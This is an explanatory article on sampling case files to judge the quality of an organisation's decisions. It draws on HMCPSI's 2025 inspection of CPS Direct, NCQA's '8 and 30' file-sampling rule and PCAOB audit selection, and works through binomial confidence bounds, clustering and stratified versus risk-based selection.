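# Sampling case records to judge the quality of an organisation's decisions

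## What inspectors infer from a sample of cases

Case sampling is a way to judge the quality of an organisation's decisions when there are too many to check them all. An inspector or auditor picks a limited number of case files, reads what the organisation recorded about each decision, grades the decisions and draws a conclusion about the organisation as a whole. Inspectors of prosecution services and children's services use this method, as do benefit agencies reviewing their own judges and accountants auditing a company's books. It may also suit companies that build advanced AI systems, to the extent that they keep records of who approved a model's release, or an exception to a safety rule, and on what evidence.

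A 2025 inspection in England and Wales is a typical example. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) is the main public prosecutor there. Its out-of-hours unit, CPS Direct, decides whether to charge suspects whom the police are holding at night, at weekends and on bank holidays, and it handled 59,517 priority cases in the year to March 2025. HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate (HMCPSI), an independent body with a statutory duty to inspect the CPS, reported on the unit that September. For HMCPSI's *CPS Direct* (2025), inspectors examined 150 files. In 100 of them the prosecutor had charged the suspect, in 25 the prosecutor had declined to charge but had sent the police a list of further enquiries (an "action plan"), and in 25 the prosecutor had dropped the case. The inspectors put the same set of about twenty questions to every file, leaving out any question that did not apply. Some of the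 results were:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the prosecutor decide within the agreed three hours? | Yes in 62.7% |
| Did the prosecutor apply the correct legal test? | Yes in 83.6% |
| Were the charges appropriate and proportionate? | Yes in 79.6% |
| Did the review include a proper case analysis and strategy? | Yes in 48.0% |
| Was the action plan proportionate and satisfactory? | Yes in 47.8% |
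| How much legal value did the prosecutor add? | Good, fair and poor in 33.3% each |

HMCPSI concluded from these answers, and from interviews, internal documents and performance data, that the public can be assured that CPS Direct consistently makes the right charging decisions. It also told the unit to improve its case analysis and action plans. The 150 files are about one for every 400 priority cases in a year, so the conclusion mostly concerns cases that the inspectors did not examine.

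HMCPSI routinely works this way and assesses more than 2,000 files a year, according to its *Annual report 2025–26* (2026). HMCPSI's *How we inspect* describes five phases of an inspection. Inspectors first decide what to examine and draft a framework with one key question and several subordinate ones. They then choose their methods and the units that will take part. In the third phase, off-site evaluation, they read the files, and they have direct electronic access to those held by the CPS. Exercises in which several inspectors grade the same files are meant to keep the marking consistent. Inspectors then visit in person to interview staff and sometimes watch cases in court. In the last phase, they evaluate the evidence and write the report.

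### Cases, files and lists

A *case* is a decision, or a linked series of decisions about the same person or matter, that a reviewer treats as a unit. The *case record*, or file, contains the documents and data the organisation keeps about the case. At CPS Direct, the most important document is a form on which the police summarise the allegation and the prosecutor records the decision and the reasons for it.

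The *population* is all the cases the inspector wants to draw a conclusion about. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the inspector draws cases, and it may omit part of the population. A *deviation* is a sampled case that fails the criterion under test. At CPS Direct, the question about the correct legal test applied to 146 of the 150 files, of which 122 passed and 24 were deviations.

*Decision quality* means how well somebody reached a decision given what they could have known at the time, regardless of how the matter turned out. Suppose a prosecutor weighs strong evidence and charges a suspect, then loses at trial because the main witness has moved abroad. A colleague charges another suspect without opening the CCTV footage, and the suspect pleads guilty the next morning. The first prosecutor made the better decision, but an inspector who counted convictions would rank the second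 higher. HMCPSI's inspectors try to avoid this kind of hindsight. For instance, when they graded whether prosecutors had considered the right court applications, they asked what one could reasonably expect at the stage the investigation had reached.

Organisations define decision quality differently. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, collected definitions used by US federal agencies. The Social Security Administration, which decides claims for disability benefits, wants decisions to be factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. The Board of Veterans' Appeals counts a decision as accurate if it is free of deficiencies. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals by federal employees, assesses the analysis of the issues as well as style and citation formatting. A quality score of 90%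 would therefore mean something different at each agency.

### Compliance, judgement and audit

A *compliance test* checks whether somebody took a required step and recorded it. One example is whether CPS Direct answered the police within three hours, and any two people who see the timestamps should agree on the answer. In a *judgement review*, an expert assesses whether the decision was sound.

In one file from HMCPSI's sample, police had arrested a man in a car and recovered drugs, phones and cash. He said that others had coerced him into selling. The prosecutor sent the police an action plan, so the file would have passed a check that a plan existed. But the inspectors who read the plan found that the prosecutor had asked for forensic work on drug wrappings, cash and a phone that the suspect already admitted possessing, and had not asked for the forensic report that would confirm what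 the drugs were.

Many questions fall between the two types. Prosecutors in England and Wales normally apply the Full Code Test, which requires a realistic prospect of conviction and a public interest in prosecuting. They may use a looser Threshold Test when the suspect is in custody, enquiries are incomplete and the police will ask the court to keep the suspect in custody. The printed question set at CPS Direct includes whether the prosecutor applied "the correct Code test, full (FCT) or threshold (TT)". In the summary HMCPSI says that prosecutors applied the test correctly, which is a stronger claim, since a prosecutor can choose the right test and still reach the wrong answer. The set has no direct question on whether charging the suspect was right. The finding that CPS Direct consistently makes the right decisions therefore depends more on the inspectors' overall reading of the files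 than on any single percentage, and it is a little hard to reconcile with the 52% of files that lacked a proper analysis. HMCPSI had reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the whole CPS in 2020, when it found that the public could be confident that charging decisions complied with the Code, but less confident that prosecutors had thought them through.

*Inspection* and *audit* overlap, and people often use the words loosely. Strictly, an auditor tests whether an organisation met a stated criterion and gives a formal opinion that outsiders can rely on. An inspector with expertise in the work assesses how well the organisation does it and usually recommends changes. Both come from outside, unlike an organisation's own checks. CPS managers grade their prosecutors' work under the Individual Quality Assessment scheme, and senior managers often tell inspectors that they know the standard of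 their casework from these assessments, according to HMCPSI (2025).

### Why the target is the system

Appeals already exist to correct mistakes in individual files. The first reason to sample files is to learn what appeals miss.

Ho and colleagues set out the argument in work for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. They start from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision on what process the government owes a person before it takes a benefit away. The court weighed the individual's interest, the government's interest and the risk that the existing procedures would lead to a wrong result. That risk is a property of the procedure as applied to everyone who goes through it. On this reading, due process protects the accuracy of the system as a whole, and giving each claimant a right of appeal secures that accuracy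 only if appeals find the errors and the agency learns from them.

Ho and colleagues doubt that appeals show how well an agency decides cases or do much to improve its later decisions. Claimants appeal the decisions they expect to win. Often only a person who was refused can appeal, so nobody contests a benefit that the agency granted in error. People without money or a lawyer let bad decisions stand, and an immigrant's chance of appealing depends partly on whether the government is detaining them. Appealed cases are therefore a misleading sample of the agency's work. In one study that they cite, of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, the error rate among cases that nobody appealed was indistinguishable from the rate among all cases. Successful appeals also do not seem to improve later decisions much. By the early 2000s the Social Security Administration had learned that its judges' decisions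 kept coming back for reconsideration for largely the same reasons, and that sending them back had not significantly changed the judges' behaviour.

The police can appeal against a decision by a CPS Direct prosecutor, but they did so in no more than two of the 150 cases that HMCPSI examined. Judging the unit by its appeals would therefore have missed almost all of the weak analysis that inspectors found in half the files. By comparing files, inspectors also identified causes. Prosecutors were using generic templates for action plans, and some set the same 14-day deadline for every action. Reviews completed in under 90 minutes tended to be poor. One such file might only reflect a prosecutor's bad night, but the same fault in dozens suggests a problem with how the unit works. In July 2025, after reading 120 files from six CPS Areas and twelve police forces, HMCPSI and the police inspectorate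 similarly concluded that the weaknesses in how police and prosecutors build cases together were structural and systemic "rather than isolated or localised".

ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) recommended that benefit agencies set standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, continuously measure their decisions against them, and use the results to find what needs improving. ACUS also wanted agencies to be able to evaluate the substance of a decision separately from the effort put into developing the case and from whether the agency followed procedure. Jerry Mashaw, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, wrote the supporting report, dated 1974. He saw an advantage in sampling over a full check, because an agency that reviews every decision corrects each error as it comes and feels less pressure to change whatever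 causes the errors. Mashaw's *Comment from Senior Fellow Jerry L. Mashaw on Quality Assurance Systems* (2021) added that most Social Security decisions are made by state examiners and never appealed, and that quality assurance is the only check on those decisions.

Random sampling has drawbacks. An accurate error rate does not help a person whose case was badly decided, and ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) states that quality assurance gives nobody a way to challenge an individual decision. Ho and colleagues concede that reviewers of a random sample may spend much of their time on kinds of cases already known to go well, and that an overall error rate alone gives managers little to act on. They would keep appeals as a source of clues, since a cluster of overturned decisions can point to a particular judge or issue. These are reasons to use appeals alongside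 random sampling, but not to treat them as a measure of overall quality.

### The five premises

To get from "83.6% of these files passed" to "this organisation usually applies the right test", an inspector needs five things to be true:

1. The list of cases is complete.
2. The cases the inspector reads represent the list.
3. The record shows how the decision-maker reached the decision.
4. The reviewer grades the decision correctly.
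5. The result holds for the organisation now, and not only for past cases.

*Sampling risk* is the risk that the sampled cases lead to a different conclusion than the whole population would. *Non-sampling risk* is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as a misread file or a misleading record. Reading more files reduces only sampling risk, so an inspector who read all 59,517 cases could still reach a wrong conclusion.

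A list is incomplete when it omits cases that belong to the population, whether by accident or deliberately. The CPS's case management system files each case under the local CPS Area and has no flag for those that CPS Direct decided. Staff identify those cases by manual entry and keep figures on volumes and timing in spreadsheets. HMCPSI calls this method prone to human error, and a case could be left off such a list without anyone noticing.

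A sample misrepresents the list when chance or the selection method favours some kinds of case over others. CPS Direct's own data allow a partial check of this sample. Prosecutors met the three-hour target in 62.7% of the sampled cases, reasonably close to the 66.9% for all the year's consultations. But they used the Threshold Test in 54.7% of the sample, compared with 66.3% of the year's priority cases. HMCPSI found no significant difference between the two tests in how well prosecutors dealt with evidence that the prosecution does not plan to use, so the imbalance probably has little effect on the answer to that question. Its effect on the other questions is harder to judge.

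A small sample is a bigger problem when inspectors compare organisations. HMCPSI read 90 cases from each of the CPS's 14 Areas to set a baseline, then repeated the exercise. *An inspection of CPS Yorkshire and Humberside* (HMCPSI, 2025) names that Area as the most improved. Its score for the value that prosecutors added rose from 59.1% to 69.0% in magistrates' court cases and from 56.0% to 67.2% in Crown Court cases. The Area's caseload in the year to March 2025 was 40,771 in the magistrates' courts and 7,582 in the Crown Court. The Chief Inspector recommended that managers elsewhere consider adopting its methods. Those methods may well be worth adopting, but with samples of this size, whichever of the 14 Areas comes top probably owes some of its lead to chance in which cases were sampled.

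A record is misleading when it leaves out thinking that took place or describes thinking that did not. In some files at CPS Direct, the prosecutor stated that they had considered the unused evidence but did not say what they had looked at or concluded. HMCPSI counted this as a failing, though inspectors could not tell from the files whether those prosecutors had skipped the work or only failed to record it.

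A grade is wrong when the reviewer misreads the file, lacks the expertise, or applies a stricter or looser standard than the rules call for. CPS Direct's staff marked 19.5% of the year's police submissions as below the agreed national standard for files. HMCPSI's inspectors failed 57.3% of those in their sample, a figure that excludes submissions CPS Direct had rejected as too poor. CPS Direct's managers were also more lenient than the inspectors on prosecutors' work. In one month's internal review, which focused on case strategy and charging decisions, the managers failed 27%, while the inspectors failed 52% on case analysis and strategy. HMCPSI describes the managers' figures as "slightly better" than its own, which understates the gap. The two exercises did not assess exactly the same things, but a difference that large suggests that the graders applied different standards.

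A result goes out of date when staff, workload or rules change after the decisions in the sample. The inspectors chose recent cases where they could, but the decisions they read were made between July 2024 and January 2025, and the report came out in September 2025. In June 2025, when volumes rose, the share of decisions that CPS Direct made within three hours fell to 59.9%, before recovering to 67.7% by August. The problem grows over longer gaps. HMCPSI declined to compare its 2025 file results with those from its 2020 inspection of charging because the cases and its methods had both changed too much for a fair comparison.

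## How many cases are enough

An inspector faces sampling risk even after picking files at random from a complete list of cases and grading every one correctly. For pass-or-fail questions, the inspector can calculate how much reading more files would reduce that risk.

### Tolerable rate, expected rate and confidence

Financial auditors face the same problem when they test a company's controls, which are routine safeguards such as a second signature on large payments. Their sampling rules, in the edition published by Ireland's audit regulator (IAASA, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530*, 2022), describe two errors that a sample can cause. The auditor may conclude that a control works better than it does, or that it works worse. Auditors worry mainly about the first error, because it can lead them to give the wrong opinion on the accounts. The second usually leads to extra work,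 which shows that the initial conclusion was mistaken. Inspectors of public services cannot count on that correction, because a poor rating based on an unlucky sample will stand if they publish it and do no further testing.

An auditor planning a test of controls considers three quantities. The *tolerable rate of deviation* is the highest rate of failure the auditor will accept in the whole population. The *expected rate* is the auditor's estimate before the test, based on earlier audits, knowledge of the company or a quick look at a few items. The *confidence* is how sure the auditor wants to be that the actual rate does not exceed the tolerable one. The sample has to be larger if the tolerable rate is lower, the expected rate is higher or the auditor wants more confidence. If the expected rate is already unacceptable, the auditor will normally skip the test because they don't expect to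 rely on the control.

ISA 530 gives the direction of these effects but no numbers, and it allows auditors to set the sample size by formula or professional judgement. Its rules for items that can't be tested as planned are stricter. If a chosen item is not relevant to the test, such as a properly cancelled cheque in a test of payment approvals, the auditor replaces it. If the documents are lost and no suitable alternative check is possible, the auditor must count the item as a deviation.

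The calculations below assume that cases are selected at random. They do not apply when the inspector picks cases for their features (purposive selection), however many files the inspector reads. QAWG's *Good Practices for Quality Assurance Reviewers* (2021), a paper by a working group of staff from the offices of US federal inspectors general, advises auditors who choose cases by judgement to state that the results cannot be used to draw conclusions about the population.

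### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that a proportion *p* of all an organisation's decisions are deviations, and that an inspector reads *n* files. If the population is large and the files are independent, the number of deviations in the sample follows the *binomial distribution*:

P(k deviations) = [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The part in square brackets is the number of ways *k* deviations can fall among *n* files, and the rest is the probability of each way. When there are no deviations, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)^n. If 10% of decisions are bad, the chance that 30 files all pass is 0.9^30, or about 4%.

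An inspector who finds no errors in a sample of 30 files can use that result to put an upper bound on the error rate in the population. The usual method is to find the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time. For an error rate p and a sample of n files, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Files read, all clean | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) |
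|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For samples of 30 or more, dividing 3 by the number of files gives nearly the same answer. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one sample in 20 would contain no errors. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the inspector knew beforehand.

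Auditors can also use the table to plan a sample. With a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor who wants 95% confidence must find no deviations in 59 files. The number falls to 45 for 90% confidence and rises to 90 for 99%. Halving the tolerable rate roughly doubles the required sample.

A test that allows no deviations often fails organisations that are good but imperfect. If an organisation's true error rate is 2%, well within the 5% limit, it passes a test of 59 files only 30% of the time. The auditor can allow a few deviations by reading more files. At the same 5% limit and 95% confidence, one deviation is acceptable in 93 files, two in 124 and three in 153. With 153 files and three allowed deviations, the organisation with the 2% error rate passes 63% of the time. An auditor who expects a higher error rate therefore needs a larger sample.

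An inspector who wants to estimate a rate and has no limit to test it against would naturally report a range. If the CPS Direct files had been a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the 83.6% pass rate for the correct legal test would run from roughly 77% to 89%. HMCPSI would have needed about four times as many files to halve the width of that range.

### NCQA's "8 and 30" rule

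The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA) accredits health plans in the United States. More than 180 million Americans belong to a plan it has accredited, according to its *Overview of Proposed Updates to Health Plan Accreditation Standards* (2026). As part of accreditation, NCQA's surveyors read files on matters such as the plan's refusals to pay for treatment, and check whether a suitably qualified person was involved and whether the plan decided in time.

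*An Explanation of the “8 and 30” File Sampling Procedure* (Valente, 2001) describes how NCQA decides how many files to read. NCQA obtains 30 files, plus ten spares to replace any that turn out not to belong in the sample. Surveyors read eight first. If all eight comply, they stop, and NCQA rates the plan high, which means compliance of 90% or more. If any of the eight fails, they read the other 22, and the rating is based on all 30. The plan is then rated high with at least 27 compliant files, medium (60% to 89%) with 18 to 26, and low with 17 or fewer.

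Valente argues that a clean set of eight files is "not very precise" but just precise enough to show that a health plan is better than low, although plans complained about being judged on so few files. Valente uses exact binomial confidence intervals. After eight clean files, a 95% interval that leaves 2.5% on each side puts compliance at 63% or more. After seven, the lower limit would be 59%, which falls in the low class, so eight is the smallest number that rules out a low plan by this standard.

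The rule is much weaker at distinguishing medium plans from high ones. The table below shows a plan's chance of passing at each step, given its true compliance, and compares the rule with a simpler one under which NCQA would always read 30 files.

| True compliance | All of the first eight pass | Classed as high under the "8 and 30" rule | Classed as high if NCQA always read 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
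| 95% | 66% | 95% | 94% |
| 90% | 43% | 72% | 65% |
| 85% | 27% | 44% | 32% |
| 80% | 17% | 23% | 12% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.03% |

A plan that complies 60% of the time has less than one chance in 50 of a high rating. A plan that complies 80% of the time should be rated medium, but it has a 17% chance of eight clean files and a 23% chance overall of a high rating. That 23% is almost twice what it would be if surveyors always read 30 files. A plan that complies exactly 90% of the time should be rated high, but NCQA would rate it medium 28% of the time.

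Valente acknowledges in a footnote that NCQA may class a medium plan as high based on eight files. NCQA's *Proposed Standards Updates to 2025 Accreditation Programs* (2023), a consultation draft, gives full marks for high compliance on the timeliness of refusals, half marks for medium and none for low, so a medium plan misclassified as high would get twice the marks it should.

In return, NCQA and the plans save work. Surveyors read an average of 15 files per test at a plan with 95% compliance and 26 at one with 80%. They spend more time on plans with problems, which seems sensible if the main aim is to catch the worst plans.

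Valente's claim in another footnote, that 30 files provide the extra precision needed to separate high plans from medium ones, is harder to defend. If 27 of 30 files comply, just enough for a high rating, the exact 95% interval runs from about 73% to 98%, which covers most of the medium class. A plan with a failure among its first eight files can score at most 29 out of 30, and even that is compatible with true compliance of about 85%. Thirty files put plans in the right class more often than not, but they cannot show with 95% confidence that a plan which reached the second step has true compliance above 90%.

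NCQA also cannot expect to detect a fault in a small share of files. NCQA's *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes to the 2026 HPA Standards and Guidelines* (2026) requires a plan to report any systemic problem it finds, such as late refusals or late re-checks of doctors' credentials, if the problem affects 5% or more of the eligible files. If a problem affected exactly 5% of files, the first eight sampled would all be clean about two-thirds of the time, and the full 30 would all be clean 21% of the time. NCQA therefore depends heavily on plans to find and report faults of that size.

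NCQA still appears to use the procedure, a quarter of a century after Valente explained it. NCQA's *Latest News* page lists the "8/30" method among its current resources, and the newest policy update there dates from December 2025. The draft standards for 2025 kept the same three classes and a random sample of up to 40 files. In June 2026 NCQA consulted on changes for 2027, and its summary of the proposals includes no changes to file sampling.

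NCQA's *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes to the 2026 UM Accreditation Standards* (2025) requires more files from corporations that review treatment requests centrally for several affiliated health plans. Surveyors must review at least 75 files from a random selection of 90. If all 75 were used for a single test and all passed, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3.9%. But the minimum applies to all the relevant file reviews combined, so any one finding may be based on fewer files.

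### Large and small populations

Plans also objected that NCQA reads 30 files whether a plan has 100 eligible cases or 10,000, and small plans felt they were under closer scrutiny. Once a population is large, its size has a negligible effect on the sample size needed, a point ISA 530 also makes. Similarly, a cook can judge a well-stirred pot of soup from one spoonful, whatever the size of the pot.

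The binomial formula assumes that taking one file does not change the proportion of bad ones among those that remain. With 10,000 files this is almost exactly true. With 100 it is not, because each clean file the inspector removes leaves the bad ones as a larger share of the rest. The *hypergeometric distribution* takes this into account. If a population of *N* cases contains *D* deviations, then:

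P(no deviations in n files) = (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with n factors in all

If 1,000 of 10,000 cases are bad, the chance that a sample of 30 files contains no bad ones is 4.2%, which matches the binomial figure to one decimal place. If ten of 100 cases are bad, the chance is 2.3%. A sample of 30 is therefore somewhat more informative in the smaller population, as the next table shows.

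| Population | Deviations that 30 clean files cannot rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | up to 948 (9.5%) |
| 1,000 | up to 93 (9.3%) |
| 100 | up to 8 (8%) |
| 50 | up to 3 (6%) |
| 40 | up to 2 (5%) |
| 30 | none |

The bound hardly changes between 1,000 and 10,000 cases. It falls quickly below 100, and at 30 the inspector has read every case, so no sampling risk remains. The low ratio of files to cases at CPS Direct is therefore not a weakness, because HMCPSI's 150 files would have been almost exactly as informative if the unit had handled ten times as many cases.

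Rules that set the sample as a percentage of the population therefore give less precise results for smaller organisations. Network Health, a US health plan, has such a rule in its *delegation and oversight policy*, which it uses to check contractors that verify doctors' credentials. One method the policy allows is to audit 5% of the files or 50 files, whichever is less, with a minimum of eight new approvals and eight renewals. Under this method, a contractor with 320 files could have 16 checked and one with 1,000 could have 50. If all the checked files passed, the auditor could rule out an error rate above about 17% at the smaller contractor and above about 6% at the larger one.

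In a very small population, sampling saves little work. Suppose an inspector wants to be 95% confident that fewer than two of an organisation's 20 decisions were bad. The inspector would have to read 16 and find none bad, so it is easier to read all 20. ISA 530 warns that sampling may be inefficient for small populations, and QAWG suggests a *census*, a review of every case, when the population is small or the auditor cannot tolerate any sampling uncertainty.

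NCQA reads every eligible file at plans that have only a few. Valente argues that this is fair because a random sample leads to the same conclusion as the whole population would, but that is true only on average. If NCQA reads every file at a small plan with 85% compliance, the plan is certain to be rated medium. A large plan with the same compliance, judged on a sample, has a 44% chance of being rated high. Reading every file removes the luck of sampling, which puts small plans just below a boundary at a disadvantage and protects those just above one.

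A census of all 20 decisions shows how the organisation handled those cases, but an accreditor presumably also wants to know how the same staff, with the same procedures, will handle the next 20. For that purpose, the past decisions are a sample of what the staff do, so the binomial bound applies again. Finding all 20 files clean is compatible with a process that goes wrong up to 14% of the time.

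### Files from the same team

So far each file has counted as a separate piece of evidence, but files from the same team tend to resemble each other because the people who wrote them share a manager, templates and habits. After reading nine poor files from one office, an inspector learns little from a tenth.

This matters because inspectors often use *two-stage sampling*: they choose some teams or offices and then choose files within each. It saves travel and means fewer offices have to prepare for a visit. Statisticians measure the cost with the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, which is 0 if files from the same team are no more alike than any others and 1 if a team's files all pass or all fail together. With *m* files from each team, the *effective sample size*, meaning the number of independent files that would give an equally precise estimate, is:

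effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For a sample of 30 files, ten from each of three teams, with a correlation within teams (ρ) of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The sample is therefore about as informative as 30 ÷ 2.8, or about 11, independent files. If overall compliance is 80%, the standard error, roughly the typical gap between the sample result and the truth, is 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for 30 independent files.

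| Sample (ρ = 0.2) | Files read | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 file from each of 30 teams | 30 | 30 |
| 3 files from each of 10 teams | 30 | 21 |
| 10 files from each of 3 teams | 30 | 11 |
| 100 files from each of 3 teams | 300 | 14 |

Reading ten times as many files from the same three teams adds almost nothing, because the inspector still knows nothing about the other teams. At this correlation, the effective size cannot exceed 15, however many files the inspector reads from those three. Sampling more teams would help far more than reading extra files from the same ones.

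The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and ρ varies between organisations. With average compliance of 80%, a ρ of 0.2 would mean that teams' own rates typically differ from the average by about 18 points, which is a wide spread. If the typical difference were 9 points, ρ would be 0.05 and the 30 files would give about as much information as 21 independently sampled files. An inspector can estimate ρ from the graded files, but three teams are too few for a reliable estimate.

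Cases decided around the same time can resemble each other, as cases from the same team can. ISA 530 says auditors can rarely draw valid conclusions about a whole population from a block of consecutive items, because neighbouring items tend to be alike. Thirty files from one busy week may mainly reflect the quality of that week's decisions.

The loss disappears if the inspector covers every team in proportion to its caseload. Differences between teams then no longer add to the sampling error, because no team's inclusion depends on chance. NCQA moved in this direction in July 2001 for *delegates*, the contractors that make some decisions on a health plan's behalf. Before then, chance determined how many files came from each delegate. Since then, a delegate that handles a quarter of a plan's refusals has supplied a quarter of the 40 files. Delegates that each handle less than 2.5% of refusals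 go into a pool, and NCQA draws a few of them at random. If 15 small delegates together handle 5% of refusals, two of the 40 places go to that group.

A delegate's share of the sample depends on its share of the decisions under review. In Valente's example, a delegate authorises emergency care for 20% of a plan's members but issues 70% of its emergency refusals. The delegate supplies 70% of the sample because NCQA is asking whether the plan handled the typical refusal properly. NCQA would need a different sample to find out how likely a typical member was to be treated properly.

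Plans had also complained that one bad file from a tiny delegate could spoil the result for the first eight. In response, NCQA made files from larger delegates more likely to be among the eight, but it did not exclude the small ones. Keeping them seems right, because their decisions also affect members. Similarly, under ISA 530 an auditor may dismiss a deviation as an anomaly only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and only after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the deviation does not represent the population.

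Valente mentions another kind of clustering, which arises because surveyors may use the same file to test several standards, for instance whether a qualified person took part in a refusal and whether the plan decided in time. A file that fails one test may be more likely to fail the other. Valente sees no problem with this, because NCQA does not compare the standards statistically and good or poor performance would show up consistently across them. Reusing files does not bias the results, but a plan's overall score will vary more by chance than it would with separate samples, because the score combines the standards and one unlucky set of files can lower several marks at once.

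### Conclusions about subgroups

A sample large enough to judge an organisation's decisions as a whole may be too small to show which team or type of case did worst. If an inspector grades 30 files, a type of case that makes up a tenth of the population will contribute about three of them. Even if all three are free of errors, the error rate for that type could still be as high as 63%.

Even a larger sample can contain too few cases of one type to judge them precisely. If 20 of the 25 dropped cases in the CPS Direct sample had passed a given question, the 95% interval for the pass rate among all dropped cases would run from 59% to 93%, even with random selection. An inspector could not tell whether prosecutors handled dropped cases better or worse than the rest.

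When an inspector compares many groups, as HMCPSI did with the 14 CPS Areas, chance can also make one of them look bad. If ten teams all comply 90% of the time and an inspector reads eight files from each, there is a 32% chance that at least one team will have three or more failures and so appear to comply no more than 63% of the time. A manager who saw only that team's result would probably want to intervene, although the team is no worse than the others.

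NCQA faced this issue when organisations that specialise in mental health care asked it to compare their files with the mental health files of general health plans. It refused to add extra mental health files to the sample of 30 because it held that each type of case needs its own sample. It already drew separate samples of 30 for emergency refusals and for refusals based on medical necessity. It also stopped filling gaps with files of another kind. When a plan had too few refusals based on medical necessity, surveyors had sometimes added refusals based on the terms of a member's cover.

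ISA 530 lets an auditor divide a population into groups, or *strata*, and sample each one, but the result for a stratum applies only to that stratum. To reach a conclusion about the whole population, the auditor has to combine the results and consider any strata that were left out. Stratifying can make the overall estimate more precise for the same number of files, but the result for each group is precise only if that group's sample is large enough.

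To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% in each of ten teams, an inspector must read 59 files from each team, 590 in total, and find no errors. Ranking teams requires even larger samples. An inspector would have to read about 200 files from each of two teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them, using the usual 5% significance test, if one complies 90% of the time and the other 80%.

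## Which cases are chosen, and who chooses them

Sample-size calculations assume that the inspector picks files at random from a complete list. But many inspectors look for cases that are likely to have gone wrong, or for a spread of different kinds of case, and many work from a list compiled by the organisation they are inspecting. They often have good reasons, but the way they choose cases limits what they can claim.

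### What each method of selection allows

In a simple random sample, every case on the list has the same chance of selection, so the inspector can estimate the failure rate for the whole list and calculate how far the estimate might be off by chance. Pulling files off a shelf without a plan does not give every case the same chance, because people may skip the thick files without noticing.

A *stratified* sample draws cases at random from each group, which guarantees enough cases from small groups. In *risk-based* selection, the inspector favours cases with warning signs, such as a very quick decision or an inexperienced decision-maker. Risk-based selection is a form of *purposive* selection, which also includes choosing cases for variety or as examples of good work.

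Suppose an organisation made 1,000 decisions last year, of which 100 were high-risk. Thirty of the high-risk decisions were bad, as were 36 of the other 900, so the overall error rate is 6.6%. An inspector with time for 100 files could choose them in several ways:

| How the inspector picks 100 files | Bad files expected | What the inspector can claim |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole list | About 7 | An estimate of the overall error rate |
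| At random, 50 high-risk and 50 others | 17 | An estimate for each group and, after weighting, for the whole |
| All 100 high-risk files | 30 | The exact rate among high-risk decisions |
| By judgement, for their features | Impossible to say | That particular faults or strengths exist |

In the stratified sample, 17% of the files are bad. That figure overstates the overall rate because half the sample comes from the high-risk tenth of the caseload. The inspector corrects for this by weighting each file by the number of decisions it represents, which is 2 for each high-risk file (100 ÷ 50) and 18 for each other file (900 ÷ 50). The sample contains 15 bad high-risk files and 2 other bad files, so the estimate is 15 × 2 + 2 × 18 = 66 bad decisions in 1,000, which is the true number.

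The same correction works for any sample that favours risky cases, if every case had some chance of selection and the inspector knows what that chance was. It fails when inspectors pick cases by judgement, because nobody knows how likely each case was to be picked. It also fails for the inspector who reads only the 100 high-risk files, because the other 900 had no chance of selection. That inspector knows that at least 30 of the 1,000 decisions are bad. If all the unread ones were bad too, the total would be 930, so the overall error rate could be anything from 3% to 93%.

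However, risk-based selection is much better at finding faults. In this example, ten high-risk files have a 97% chance of including at least one bad decision, compared with about 50% for ten files drawn at random from the whole list. Purposive selection can also pick out rare cases. If one case in 100 involves a child who has gone missing from care, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of including no such case.

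HMCPSI's sample at CPS Direct had a fixed number of cases for each of three outcomes, so that inspectors would have some dropped cases to read. But a pooled result, such as the 83.6% pass rate for the correct legal test, describes the unit's whole caseload only if the three outcomes occur there in roughly the same ratio as in the sample, or if the inspectors weight the results.

### Audits picked for their risk

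The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The cases are audits the firms have carried out. Under the U.S. Code's *15 USC 7214*, the PCAOB selects the audits itself and has to cover various offices and staff within each firm. According to an older speech by a board member, the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, inspectors visited firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years, and they examined about 50 to 55 audits a year at each of the largest. NACD's *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member*, a summary of an event for company directors, gives a similar figure for the four biggest firms and around 30 for firms in the next tier.

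According to the PCAOB's *2026 inspections procedures*, inspectors generally use both risk-based and random methods, and the firm cannot limit or influence their choice. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* adds that most selections depend on an internal evaluation of which audits have a heightened risk of material misstatement, meaning an error in the company's accounts large enough to matter to investors. Inspectors also choose which parts of each audit to review. The magazine CFO reported that Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, said these were often the most difficult or inherently uncertain parts.

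The PCAOB warns that an inspection report gives no assurance that a firm's work is free of other deficiencies. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), written on behalf of the audit profession, adds that the results do not come from a representative sample of a firm's audits, because the PCAOB mixes risk-based and random selection. Audit firms benefit if readers don't treat bad results as typical, but the point is correct. If 40% of a firm's inspected audits have deficiencies, the rate across all its audits is probably lower, assuming that the PCAOB can tell which audits are risky. The 40% alone is not enough to calculate how much lower. A fall in the rate between years is also hard to interpret, because the inspectors may have picked easier audits.

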